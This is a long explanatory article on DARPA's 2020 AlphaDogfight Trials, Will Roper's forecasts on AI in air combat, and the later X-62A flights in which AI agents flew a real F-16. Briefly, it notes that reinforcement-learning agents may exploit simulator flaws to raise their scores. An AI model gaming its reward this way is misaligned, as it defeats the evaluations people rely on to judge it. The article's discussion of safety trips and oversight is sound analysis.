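# Will Roper and the move from simulated to live dogfights between AI and human pilots

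## The simulated contest of August 2020 and what it tested

On 20 August 2020 an AI agent, software trained to choose an aircraft's manoeuvres, beat an experienced US Air Force pilot by five fights to none in a flight simulator. Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, had built the agent. The match closed the AlphaDogfight Trials, a year-long contest that DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, ran among eight teams. DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) had set out a plan to move such software from simulation to small drones and then to full-sized fighters. The result therefore raised the questions of whether the agent would keep its advantage in a live dogfight, a mock fight between real aircraft with no weapons fired, and when anyone would test this.

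Will Roper was among the officials who publicly predicted what AI would do next in air combat. He became the Air Force's assistant secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics in February 2018, according to his official Air Force biography, *Dr. Will Roper*, and left in January 2021. According to Airman Magazine, in 2019 he oversaw more than $40 billion a year in research, development and purchasing. He did not oversee DARPA, a Defense Department agency outside the Air Force, and he ran neither the trials nor the programme that grew out of them.

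### Why DARPA began with the dogfight

A dogfight, which the military also calls within-visual-range combat, is a fight between aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other. Each pilot tries to point the aircraft's nose, and so its gun, at the opponent while staying out of the opponent's aim. Pilots usually do this by getting behind the opponent and staying there. Fighter pilots told researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, one of the eight teams, that this was critical to winning (GTRI, 2020).

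DARPA's 2019 announcement said that dogfighting "should be rare in the future", but the agency started with it as a way to build trust in AI. New fighter pilots learn to dogfight as soon as they can take off, navigate and land, which shows instructors how far they can trust them. DARPA wanted AI to earn trust in the same way. Its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), launched in 2019 with the trials as a forerunner, aimed to have software handle the split-second manoeuvring while the human in the cockpit directed a group of uncrewed aircraft. Colonel Dan Javorsek, the former F-16 pilot who managed ACE, complained in Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* that other autonomy projects had focused on combat beyond visual range, which is not where the Air Force starts its own pilots.

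DARPA's choice was also convenient, because dogfighting is a part of air combat that suits machine learning unusually well. A dogfight has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the physics of the aircraft limits what either side can do. A computer can score it, so software can practise repeatedly without a human judge.

### The rules of the contest

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the contest, which DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe from the organisers' side in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. The eight teams, which ranged from Lockheed Martin to a firm of four people, started work in September 2019. Their agents fought opponents written by APL in rounds in November 2019 and January 2020. The easiest opponent, "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile. Another recognised the state of the fight and gave a scripted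 response, and the hardest had learned by fighting copies of itself.

In the first round, Javorsek recalled, many agents flew into the ground or stopped pursuing the enemy and flew off in some direction. By January the leading agents were flying something like the basic manoeuvres that pilots learn. The pandemic then delayed the final, and APL used the time for an extra round in May 2020 in which the teams' agents fought each other. The final moved from Las Vegas to a live internet broadcast on 18–20 August.

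In the final, every agent flew a simulated F-16, using an open-source flight model that limited it to turns a real F-16 could make. The Lockheed Martin team gives the most exact account of the rules in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023). The simulator ran at 50 steps a second. It gave each agent its own aircraft's position, speed, acceleration and attitude (how the aircraft is tilted and pointed), and the opponent's position, speed and attitude. The people involved called this perfect state information because it had no sensor noise, and no pilot in a real fight has it. The agent controlled the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle.

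The only weapon was a forward gun, and even the gun fired no bullets. An aircraft took damage whenever it sat inside a cone 2 degrees wide, one degree to either side of the line of its opponent's nose, at a distance of between 500 and 3,000 feet. With *d* as the distance in feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

which gives nothing at 3,000 feet, half a unit at 1,750 feet and a full unit at 500. Inside 500 feet the damage fell to zero again. A fight ended when either aircraft's "health" ran out. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet also lost, and after 300 seconds the fight was a draw.

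Under this formula, a contestant wins by getting close and pointing the aircraft very steadily. Two F-16s that meet head-on at 500 miles per hour each will cross the whole scoring band in about 1.7 seconds, so a human has little time to correct aim that is a degree off. Because the damage was immediate, nobody had to aim ahead of a moving target, as a pilot with a real gun must. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, likened the weapon to a laser beam.

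### How the agents learned to fight

Most of the agents that did well relied on reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most. The simulator gave a reward only for damage, and a beginner that flies more or less at random almost never gets an opponent into the 2-degree cone where it can do damage, so it has nothing to learn from. For Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second, Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards, with advice from fighter pilots. The agent earned rewards for pointing at the opponent or closing on it from behind, and received penalties for sitting in the opponent's sights or sinking towards the 1,000-foot floor.

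The team trained three policies, each on a different mixture of these rewards. A policy is a learned rule that turns the state of the fight into control movements. One policy tried to get behind the opponent. An "aggressive shooter" took close, damaging shots even if they exposed it to a counter-attack, and a "conservative shooter" took weaker shots to keep its advantage. Another network, the policy selector, chose which of the three would fly ten times a second, based on the state of the fight. The word "hierarchical" in the paper's title refers to this arrangement.

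The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, maximises the expected reward plus a bonus for randomness in the agent's choices. The bonus keeps the agent experimenting in situations where nothing yet works well, and matters less where one action clearly yields the most reward. The team began with easy scripted opponents and brought in harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent, once it was winning more than half its fights. Each of the three policies took up to a month to train.

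Pope and colleagues found that the same network gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million when run on a different make of graphics processor. At 50 decisions a second, the difference grew until it sometimes turned a win into a loss. The researchers fixed the problem by dropping the extra decimal places. The finding applies more to single fights than to an agent's average performance, but it bears on the move to real aircraft because their sensors have errors far larger than one part in a million.

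Heron's developers described their agent mainly in interviews, and in less detail. Host reports in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* that Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, credited the victory to using reinforcement learning at every level, from the controls up to the tactics, whereas some rivals also used hand-written expert rules. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Heron trained more than 100 agents with different goals and network designs, then made another agent fight all of them repeatedly so that it would not specialise against one style. Ben Bell, Heron's senior machine learning engineer, said in Aviation Today that the agent moved the controls only about ten times a second, while most rivals did so around 50 times. That made its flying smoother and forced it to commit to a flight path that would keep the opponent in the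 cone.

*AI Versus Ace*, an article from the week after the final, says the agent had fought 4 billion simulated dogfights, "equivalent to roughly 12 years of combat experience". The two figures cannot both be right, since each fight would then have lasted about a tenth of a second. Heron probably meant 4 billion control decisions, which at ten a second would take between 12 and 13 years.

### Heron's agent against "Banger"

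On the last day Heron's agent beat Aurora Flight Sciences' by 17 kills to 2 in the semifinal and Lockheed Martin's by 16 to 4 in the final. Pope and colleagues reported that Lockheed's agent scored 7 per cent more shots than Heron's, but from farther away, where the formula gave less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off and manoeuvre for a better position, while Heron's kept attacking. They suspected that this came from their training method. They had multiplied the aircraft's health by ten to lengthen the practice fights, which trained the agent to be patient, but fights in the contest were often decided in the first exchange. When Heron's agent won those exchanges, it usually had little health left.

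The human opponent was a District of Columbia Air National Guard pilot whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, Banger. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, its counterpart to the Navy's TOPGUN school. He wore a virtual reality headset. The five fights began at various altitudes from neutral positions, with neither side ahead. In the first four, the agent quickly shot him down around the merge, when the two aircraft meet and pass. In the fifth, he changed his approach and turned hard away, out of the plane of the agent's attack. He survived the early passes but still lost. Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* notes that he did not land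 a hit in any of the five fights.

Heron's agent beat Banger mostly with a single tactic. It turned straight at him, fired, and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). Human pilots do not practise this. Air Force training rules keep them at least 500 feet apart and normally rule out head-on gun attacks, partly to prevent accidents and partly because a pilot who destroys an enemy at that range may fly into the wreckage. Banger began the match following these rules, but the agent was not bound by them. It also faced no risk from wreckage, because the simulator stopped the fight as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero.

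Bell told Sandboxx News that an agent with a 51 per cent chance of a kill at a neutral merge would take it. That is the correct policy in a simulator, where an agent that loses a fight loses only a point. Few commanders would accept it routinely with a crew aboard or an aircraft that someone has to pay for. Bell said Heron could train the agent to value its own safety more, which is surely true, but nobody measured how many of the five fights in its 5-0 win a more cautious agent would still have won.

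The other large objection is that the agent had perfect state information. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated on the final, called its aim "superhuman" but also pointed out that it had exact knowledge of both aircraft. APL had tried to offset this advantage with a headset display that gave Banger his opponent's range, closing speed and relative altitude, and an icon that showed where the other aircraft was when he lost sight of it. He still had to read all this through a headset that The Decoder describes as low-resolution, while the agent received the same information directly as numbers.

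The absence of physical strain, however, helped Banger. In the fifth fight he pulled turns at 9G, nine times the force of gravity, which would have severely strained his body in a real cockpit. He was also in no danger, which may have made it easier to experiment.

Verdict reported that Javorsek cautioned after the match that the result did not rule out the agent "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that nobody had thought of. Reinforcement learning is prone to this because it favours whatever raises the score, including flaws in the simulator. Lockheed Martin's agent, which had a different design and flew less recklessly, also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5-0. That makes a quirk of Heron's software an unlikely explanation, but a flaw in the simulator or an advantage built into the rules would have helped both agents.

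### The critics and DARPA's answer

Some former pilots thought they could learn very little from the result. In Business Insider's *Former Navy TOPGUN instructor says the AI that defeated a human pilot*, Guy Snodgrass, a retired Navy pilot and TOPGUN instructor with a background in computer science, said that Banger had to play "the AI's game" and that the same algorithm "would have crashed and burned pretty quick" in a real dogfight. John Venable, a former Air Force F-16 pilot, called the contest "gamed to a point where you can't beat it" because the agent seemed to have information it would lack in the air.

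Their complaint about information is sound, and the organisers conceded it. DeMay and colleagues list perfect state information among the contest's "unrealistic characteristics". Snodgrass's forecast, however, concerned the agent as it stood in August 2020, and DARPA had no plan to put that agent into an aircraft unchanged. Both men expected the military to have autonomous combat aircraft before long.

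David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, opened the final by declaring the tools ready for weapons designers to use. His colleague Javorsek claimed much less. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), he described an agent that had beaten a human "in this limited environment" and said the goal was to earn the respect of fighter pilots. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would consider the event a success if it convinced just a couple of them.

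By that standard, he had some evidence. Commander Colin Price, who led a Navy F/A-18 squadron, wrote that the 5-0 score had not made him look for a new job, but that he was ready to invite AI into the cockpit. Javorsek did not expect a simulator to persuade many more pilots. "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone," he told Pressman on the day of the match. ACE's next task was to put the algorithms into real aircraft and measure whether the pilots aboard trusted them.

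## What Roper said, and the dates officials gave for a live dogfight

Roper gave no date for a live dogfight between AI and a human pilot in his keynote speech of September 2020, his press session that December or his long interview on military AI in 2024. The dates came from an Air Force researcher, a general, DARPA and the defence secretary. Roper's forecasts were about which aircraft AI should fly alone, which it should fly with a human, and how an enemy would try to defeat it.

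### Skyborg and the question about a drone test

Much of what Roper said about AI in combat referred to Skyborg, the Air Force programme to put AI in low-cost drones that fly with crewed fighters. In *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, he recalled that the Strategic Capabilities Office, the Pentagon unit he led before 2018, had begun talking about a "Skyborg" in 2016. The public affairs staff disliked the name, so the office changed it to Avatar. Roper revived the original name once he ran Air Force acquisition, for an Air Force Research Laboratory programme to write flying software that different drones could share. In 2019 he pictured an AI wingman that would train and learn alongside its human pilot, according to Air Force Times' *Introducing Skyborg, your new AI wingman*.

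The drones were to be attritable, or cheap enough to risk and lose in combat. Roper wanted them to fly ahead of the crewed fighter, where they could find threats or carry weapons into places too dangerous for a person. They would also confuse the enemy, who could not tell whether a radar blip was a cheap drone or an F-35. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Roper at CSIS, said a forerunner of Skyborg had aimed for $3 million an aircraft, while an F-35 costs $80 million to $100 million.

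On 9 June 2020, ten weeks before Heron's agent won its simulated match, someone at a Mitchell Institute video event asked Roper how a planned test fitted into the Air Force's wider work on drones. The Research Laboratory was planning to fly an autonomous drone against a piloted fighter in July 2021. *Air Force Will Pit a Drone Against a Fighter Jet in Aerial Combat Test* (Pawlyk, 2020) quoted his answer, in which he talked about partnership between fighters and drones but not about how the contest might go. He said a fighter could send a drone ahead as its sensor, jammer or shooter, and he expected such pairings to be a hallmark of the next generation of air power. He also said of Skyborg, "No one has flown with a digital pilot."

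### September 2020: the human advantage

Roper's next major statement was *Disruptive Agility for a Disruptive World*, his keynote to the Air Force Association's online conference. *Acquisition chief calls for disruptive agility, new digital paradigm* (Wilson, 2020) dates the speech to 15 September 2020. Roper spoke mostly about designing aircraft digitally and buying from commercial companies, and did not mention dogfights or DARPA's contest. He brought up AI when describing a test held 12 days earlier, in which networked sensors and AI software tracked stand-ins for cruise missiles and a human gave the order to fire at one.

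Roper said that machines making decisions with other machines was the technology he feared most, because he did not know its consequences and because it had weaknesses that people lack. He still wanted the Air Force to have it, saying that the only thing worse than fighting AI "is fighting without it". For years, officials could end arguments about a new technology by saying that American forces would adopt and use it faster than anyone else. AI was the first technology that "could undermine human advantage itself".

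Roper expanded on this argument in December. He had sat through many Pentagon meetings about rival technologies where people concluded that American operators' greater experience would decide the matter. He said AI might cancel this advantage because it makes decisions so quickly. Banger's 5-0 defeat is a small example, but Roper's claim was far broader, and he worded it as a possibility.

### ARTUµ, the AI co-pilot on the U-2

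On 15 December 2020 an Air Force pilot flew a U-2 spy plane while an AI called ARTUµ ran the radar and tactical navigation. Its developers had trained it on more than 500,000 simulations, according to Defense One's *The Air Force Used AI to Operate the Radar on a U-2* (2020). During a simulated missile strike, ARTUµ searched for enemy launchers while the pilot used the same radar to watch for hostile aircraft. In a U.S. Air Force release, Roper called this the first time anyone had put AI "safely in command of a U.S. military system". The wing at Beale Air Force Base listed ARTUµ as a pilot on the flight manifest, but because ARTUµ did not fly the aircraft, the flight was no evidence that AI could manoeuvre a fighter.

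### December 2020: why AI should fly some aircraft alone and not others

Three days later Roper took questions from the Defense Writers Group (2020), a forum for defence reporters at George Washington University. One reporter asked whether the Air Force meant to remove the human from the U-2, and whether that was a couple of years away or decades. Roper replied that it depended on the mission. For many missions, he said, "we're ready today", and he expected ARTUµ or something like it to fly a Skyborg drone "in the near future". He gave no specific year. He gave his fullest account of AI in air combat when he explained why he treated drones and crewed fighters differently.

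Roper started with games such as chess and Go, where a winning AI either knows the rules or works them out quickly by playing against itself. He put a DARPA simulator in the same class, calling it a video game with rules that are "fairly well understood". The transcript has "star-fighting simulator", which is probably a mishearing of "dogfighting", since the AlphaDogfight final had taken place four months earlier. If so, Roper regarded the AI's 5-0 victory in that final as a win in a game.

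He thought that war as a whole was different. When a country such as the United States or China uses everything it has, he said, "the fundamental principles will be difficult to derive". His point was that even a perfectly logical enemy would have so many weapons, sensors and tricks to combine that software could not work out the rules from practice. Breaking Defense's *NGAD Likely To Carry AI Copilot; Next Step Certifying Them Flight Ready* gave a different and weaker explanation, that war is not necessarily logical because humans run it.

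AI improves by finding rules in situations it has met and extrapolating from them, so an enemy can try to create situations where the extrapolation goes wrong. Roper called such techniques counter-AI, and in the 2024 interview he gave jamming, spoofing and "algorithmic camouflage" as examples. At another Mitchell Institute event, which Janes covered, he spoke of preparing pilots for an adversary trying to thwart their "convolutional neural network", a type of software often used to recognise objects in images.

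Roper expected enemy countermeasures to defeat AI at least some of the time. A Skyborg drone would "almost certainly hit AI countermeasures" and might fail, but the Air Force could accept losing it. A next-generation fighter would cost far more and carry out more critical missions. Roper said AI was too powerful on a good day to leave behind but "too fragile" on a bad day to have complete control. He was confident that the fighter would have an AI co-pilot, perhaps ARTUµ itself, but thought it should mainly support a human who could take over when an enemy was interfering with the AI.

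Roper wanted to give pilots a "knob" to adjust how much the AI did. They would learn when to trust it, much as they learn how far to rely on their aircraft's stealth. The software would run in containers, sealed compartments that he compared to a breaker box, so the AI would have either full control of a function or none. The U-2's pilot had given ARTUµ control of the radar and navigation. A pilot flying through dense enemy radar coverage might also give it the stick and rudder. Roper argued that this design turned a safety risk into a mission risk, which commanders already know how to judge.

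That last step holds for a radar but is much weaker for flight controls. An AI that misreads a radar picture may spoil a mission, but one that misjudges its height can kill the crew, and a container does not improve its judgement. The pilot also has to notice the mistake in time, which may mean within minutes on a long U-2 reconnaissance flight but means within a second or two at the merge of a dogfight. Roper told CSIS that the cycle of observing, deciding and acting would eventually become "a knot that's so small there can't be a human inside". If he was right, a human can correct the AI's mistakes only while combat stays slow enough for a human to react.

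Roper's argument is of little help in predicting who would win a live dogfight. A dogfight is much more like a game than like war as he described it, so by his reasoning AI should learn it well. He was worried about an enemy who deliberately deceives the software, and a mock dogfight in which the human pilot only tries to outfly the agent would barely test for that.

Roper's claim that AI was ready to fly drones "today" is also narrower than it sounds. In the same session he said that the Air Force had no process for certifying AI operators and was only starting to devise one. He also said "We have none of that today" about the knowledge pilots would need to trust AI under known conditions. He can only have meant that the Air Force could accept the risk of sending AI on such missions, because no one had yet shown that the software could fly them.

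How much risk was acceptable depended on the drone's price. By 2024 the Air Force was planning Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the drones that followed Skyborg. Allen cited Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall as expecting each to cost about a third as much as an F-35, which Allen put at $25 million to $30 million, or eight to ten times the old $3 million target. Roper welcomed the programme but warned against drones that were too expensive to lose and too ordinary to change a battle. His reasons for keeping a human in the fighter apply more to a drone as its cost rises.

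Roper did not claim to know how effective counter-AI would be. Fooling AI might be so easy that both sides would do it constantly and neither would gain much from having AI. Or measures and countermeasures might balance, as they have with radar and stealth, in which case a careful planner could still gain an advantage. He wanted people to attack the software to find out, and the Air Force was considering entering ARTUµ in a challenge at the DEF CON hackers' conference the following August.

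### Could rivalry push AI into use too early?

Near the end of the session, a reporter from the Center for Public Integrity asked whether competition with China and Russia might push the United States into using AI too early, especially in lethal systems. Roper said he feared the opposite, that the United States would keep its ethical standards and fall behind. It would refuse to hand AI some decisions that its rivals would hand over, so it would have to work harder to keep up. Because AI was speeding up the development of AI, he said, "you can't beat exponential curves," and a country that stayed out too long might never catch up.

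Roper answered a slightly different question. He described the competitive pressure vividly, and clearly felt it, but did not say what would stop it from rushing an unready system into service. Earlier in the session he had said that it made no sense to study things at length in the era of AI, and that it was better to "let the AI start doing and learning". There is a good argument for that when the AI's job is limited, as it was on the U-2, because pilots cannot develop a feel for software they never fly with. The argument is much harder to make for a weapon, because its first mistake may wrongfully kill someone.

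Roper held to most of this in his November 2024 CSIS interview. AI agents had flown in live dogfights by then, but he did not mention them. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) dates the first of these dogfights to September 2023. Roper still expected human pilots "for the foreseeable future", because AI would be "very dupable". He also recalled an F-22 pilot who wanted to give up flying the jet to train AI. The pilot told a room of astonished four-star generals that he had joined the Air Force to do things nobody had done before. Roper said this helped win over senior officers who had worried about Skyborg's effect on pilot culture.

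### The dates other officials gave

Steve Rogers, who led the Research Laboratory team behind the planned drone test, gave the earliest date. In May 2018 he told the newsletter Inside Defense about a "big moonshot" that would put machine learning into an older fighter such as the F-16 and then into a newer one. He made a point about experience similar to one Roper made later. The best human pilots had a couple of thousand hours, he said, and he wanted to add a system with "literally millions of hours of training time".

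Later accounts disagree about what he promised. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Test Fighter Drone Against Human Pilot* (2020), the team aimed to show promise within 18 months. The War Zone's *Manned Fighter To Face Autonomous Drone Next Year In Sci-Fi Movie-Like Showdown* (2020) reports that he planned to hold the dogfight itself within that time. Eighteen months from May 2018 was November 2019. If The War Zone's version is right, the later date of July 2021 was about 20 months behind schedule, not the seven given in the article.

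On 4 June 2020, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, announced the July 2021 date for a live dogfight, but said in the same talk that Rogers was "probably going to have a hard time getting to that flight next year". He added, "If he does it, great." He pointed out that companies had spent billions of dollars on self-driving cars over a decade without putting a fully autonomous one on the road.

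It is unclear whether the July 2021 test took place. Roper's remarks in December 2020 make it unlikely that the laboratory met the date. He was then presenting software that ran a radar as the first AI operator on any American military system. Unless the laboratory had a far more advanced system in secret, it would have had seven months to progress from that software to a drone that could fight a piloted jet.

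DARPA and the defence secretary, Mark Esper, both gave their dates on 9 September 2020. In *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, Esper praised the AI agent's "resounding victory" and said the simulations would lead to "a real-world competition involving full-scale tactical aircraft in 2024". He did not say who would compete against whom. Peterson (2020), in *Esper Says Air Combat Showdown Between Human and AI Pilots Will Happen in 2024*, took him to mean human pilots against AI, which is a natural reading because Esper had just described Banger's defeat.

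DARPA was more guarded. *AI To Fly In Dogfight Tests By 2024*, a Breaking Defense article, reports that when asked about Esper's announcement, the agency declined to call the flights a competition between humans and AI and preferred "human-machine teaming". Some flights would set a human-AI team against humans without AI, and others would set two human-AI teams against each other. The main measurement was how far the pilots aboard trusted the AI, which DARPA said it would gauge by using sensors to measure their attention and stress.

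The agency also gave a schedule in US government fiscal years, which start in October of the previous calendar year. Host (2020) published it in calendar dates for Janes and put the final stage, two aircraft against two, in October to December 2024. This was probably a conversion error, because the first quarter of fiscal year 2024 was October to December 2023.

| Who | When they said it | What would happen | Date given |
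|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Rogers, Air Force Research Laboratory | May 2018 | First promising results (Air & Space Forces Magazine) or the dogfight itself (The War Zone) | Within 18 months, so by November 2019 |
| Jack Shanahan, Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | 4 June 2020 | An autonomous drone fights a piloted fighter | July 2021, which he doubted |
| DARPA | 9 September 2020 | Live dogfights, one aircraft against one | January to March 2023 |
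| DARPA | 9 September 2020 | Live dogfights, two against one | July to September 2023 |
| DARPA | 9 September 2020 | Live dogfights, two against two | October to December 2023 (Host has 2024) |
| Mark Esper, defence secretary | 9 September 2020 | A "real-world competition" between full-scale tactical aircraft | 2024 |

Under DARPA's schedule, every stage would have finished before calendar year 2024. Esper may have been referring to fiscal year 2024, when the two-against-two flights were scheduled, or to DARPA's plan to hand the ACE programme to the Air Force in 2024. Either would make his date compatible with DARPA's.

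DARPA had not settled on an aircraft. Its spokesman, Jared Adams, told Host that the agency would probably use the L-39, a light jet trainer, for the first flights, but that it might use F-16s instead. Either way, each aircraft would carry a human safety pilot who could step in if something went wrong.

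## How AI agents came to fly a real F-16 against a human pilot

DARPA's 2019 plan had AI agents flying small drones before full-sized fighters. The agency later skipped the drones and put the agents into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 owned by the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then the manager of ACE, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that skipping the drones saved "a year or more".

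### An F-16 that imitates a simulated F-16

The X-62A, also called VISTA, has served as a flying simulator since the 1990s. Its computers can make it handle like a different aircraft, such as a transport or business jet, so that test pilots can feel how that aircraft flies. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023), the Air Force Research Laboratory spent about $15 million upgrading it. The upgrade included Lockheed Martin software called SACS, which lets the X-62A run AI agents from different organisations.

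The X-62A's ability to imitate other aircraft made the move from the simulator easier. The agents had learned to fly a mathematical model of an F-16, but no real aircraft behaves exactly like its model, and individual F-16s differ slightly from one another. The X-62A, though itself an F-16, therefore imitated the simulated one. The agent sent stick, rudder and throttle commands to the simulated aircraft. The software calculated how that aircraft would respond, then moved the X-62A's control surfaces to produce the same response. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight controls engineer for the aircraft, described this arrangement in a DARPA video quoted in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

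Another program, ADOM, connected each team's agent to the aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL, which had built the 2020 simulator, wrote ADOM and put simulated weapons and the training rules into it. APL also set up the communication links that let the pilots and the ground team see what was happening.

On a typical test, a pilot in the back seat flew the X-62A to the right height and speed. The person in the front seat loaded the simulated F-16, and the pilot switched it on. The person in front then used a tablet to load an AI agent and chose one of several planned tests. Pressing a button in the cockpit gave the agent control.

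### What the agent knew about its opponent

Critics of the 2020 contest had complained that the agent had perfect state information. In the X-62A flights, the agent kept much of this advantage. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the agent received "all requisite data from the adversary" and did not have to work out its opponent's position from sensor readings. Search says this data may amount to fewer than 100 numbers, while sensors could produce megabits of data every second for the aircraft's computers to interpret.

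Position data from a real aircraft contains small errors and arrives slightly late, so the agent's information was presumably no longer perfect. But the opponent transmitted its position, which no real enemy would do, so the agent did not have to find it with radar or keep track of it against the sun. Search also notes that the X-62A flights did not include contested environments, where an enemy may jam sensors or satellite navigation. The flights tested how well the agents could manoeuvre a real fighter, but not how they would handle the deception that Roper expected from an enemy.

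### Safety limits and safety pilots

The rules for the X-62A were far stricter than those of the 2020 simulator. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, and breaking either limit ended the fight. Shield AI bought Heron Systems in 2021 and was one of the companies whose agents flew the aircraft.

The agents also had to learn not to overload the aircraft's structure. Hefron told reporters that the simulations had lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The team added those rules before the live dogfights.

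The X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that is separate from the agents, so safety did not depend on what they had learned. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s, and it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system switches off the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The limits lie well inside what an F-16 can do, which leaves room to recover. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because things still seem to be going wrong before they improve. He said the trips made each test no riskier than normal F-16 flying, even with "completely unproven robots" at the controls.

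The safety pilot could also switch off the agent at any time and return to the ordinary F-16 controls. Safety pilots had to be F-16 instructors with special training on the X-62A, and only three people were qualified in late 2022.

The trips solve part of the problem with Roper's "knob", because they don't depend on the pilot noticing a mistake. However, they only catch mistakes that break a limit somebody has set, so they won't switch off an agent that makes a foolish turn at a safe height, speed and distance.

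Switching off an agent also ends the manoeuvre, which is a drawback when the purpose is to test hard flying. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler method tried on the X-62A. Software continuously calculates whether a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, could still keep the aircraft within its limits. As the margin shrinks, the software blends more of the backup manoeuvre into the original commands, until it replaces them completely. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on G-force, altitude and area even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human gave the commands on all five flights, so they did not show how the method would work with an AI agent.

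### Retraining the agents between flights

Before an agent could fly, engineers tested it in a software simulation and then on real aircraft hardware on the ground. Shield AI's agents fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents. To qualify for live flight, an agent had to win more than 90 per cent of the fights it started on the offensive and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive. These requirements are little evidence of how the agents performed in the air.

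On early test flights, the pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb tying its closing speed to its distance from the target. The engineers built this into the training, and the company says precision and safety improved on the next tests. Heron's agent had beaten Banger in 2020 by charging straight at him, so it is not very surprising that agents trained in a similar way needed this correction.

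Engineers could make such changes overnight or faster. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) that engineers had uploaded new software while the X-62A was waiting to take off. In the air, the crew could switch between versions of the same agent between fights.

Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, whose failure could endanger the aircraft. Shield AI told The Aviationist (*AI Agents in Action*, 2024) that engineers made more than 30,000 of those changes in four weeks, while also adjusting up to 8 million neural network parameters in each agent. Parameters are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the network does.

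The 100,000 changed lines of code that officials often cited measure how much work the team did, not how much the agents improved, since retraining can greatly change an agent's behaviour without altering any code. The speed of the changes is more impressive, because developers normally have to check flight-critical software at length before each new version flies. The X-62A team could work faster because it did not change the safety trips, a proven system that would switch off any new version that misbehaved.

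### December 2022: the first flights

On 9 December 2022 an Air Force pilot gave control of the X-62A to an AI agent over the Mojave Desert. Less than two hours later the aircraft took off again with a different AI. ACE tested its agents in dogfighting, while the Air Force Research Laboratory tested its own in navigation and combat beyond visual range. All the opposing aircraft were computer simulations.

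Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. Breaking Defense reported that the first flights were delayed from 1 December to 9 December, and that ACE flew about eight sorties and the laboratory about six. The EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL teams supplied ACE's agents.

A Lockheed Martin announcement in I-Connect007's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* refers to a "17-plus hour flight by an AI agent", which was almost certainly the total for several flights. Ekwall's *This AI-Controlled Jet Fighter Has Now Flown Against Human Pilots* gives 17 hours as the time logged across the early test flights, an average of about 85 minutes over 12 flights.

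Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he said were to be expected. He did not describe them. KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader* quotes Gray as saying that until you fly, "It's all guesswork," and reports that engineers put the flight data back into the simulator so that the agents could learn from it.

Shortly before these flights, Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, told Breaking Defense that a demonstration against human pilots in real fighters was "still quite a ways out", but it took place about ten months later.

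### September 2023: a piloted F-16

The live dogfights took place over a couple of weeks in September 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. An AI agent flew the X-62A with two people aboard, and a human pilot flew an ordinary F-16 against it.

The team began with defensive manoeuvres, in which the agent tried to escape an attacker. This was probably the safest place to start, because the human pilot behind it could control the distance between the aircraft. The agent then moved on to offensive manoeuvres and finally to high-aspect engagements, in which the two aircraft fly nose to nose. Some fights started evenly, and others started with one aircraft at a disadvantage.

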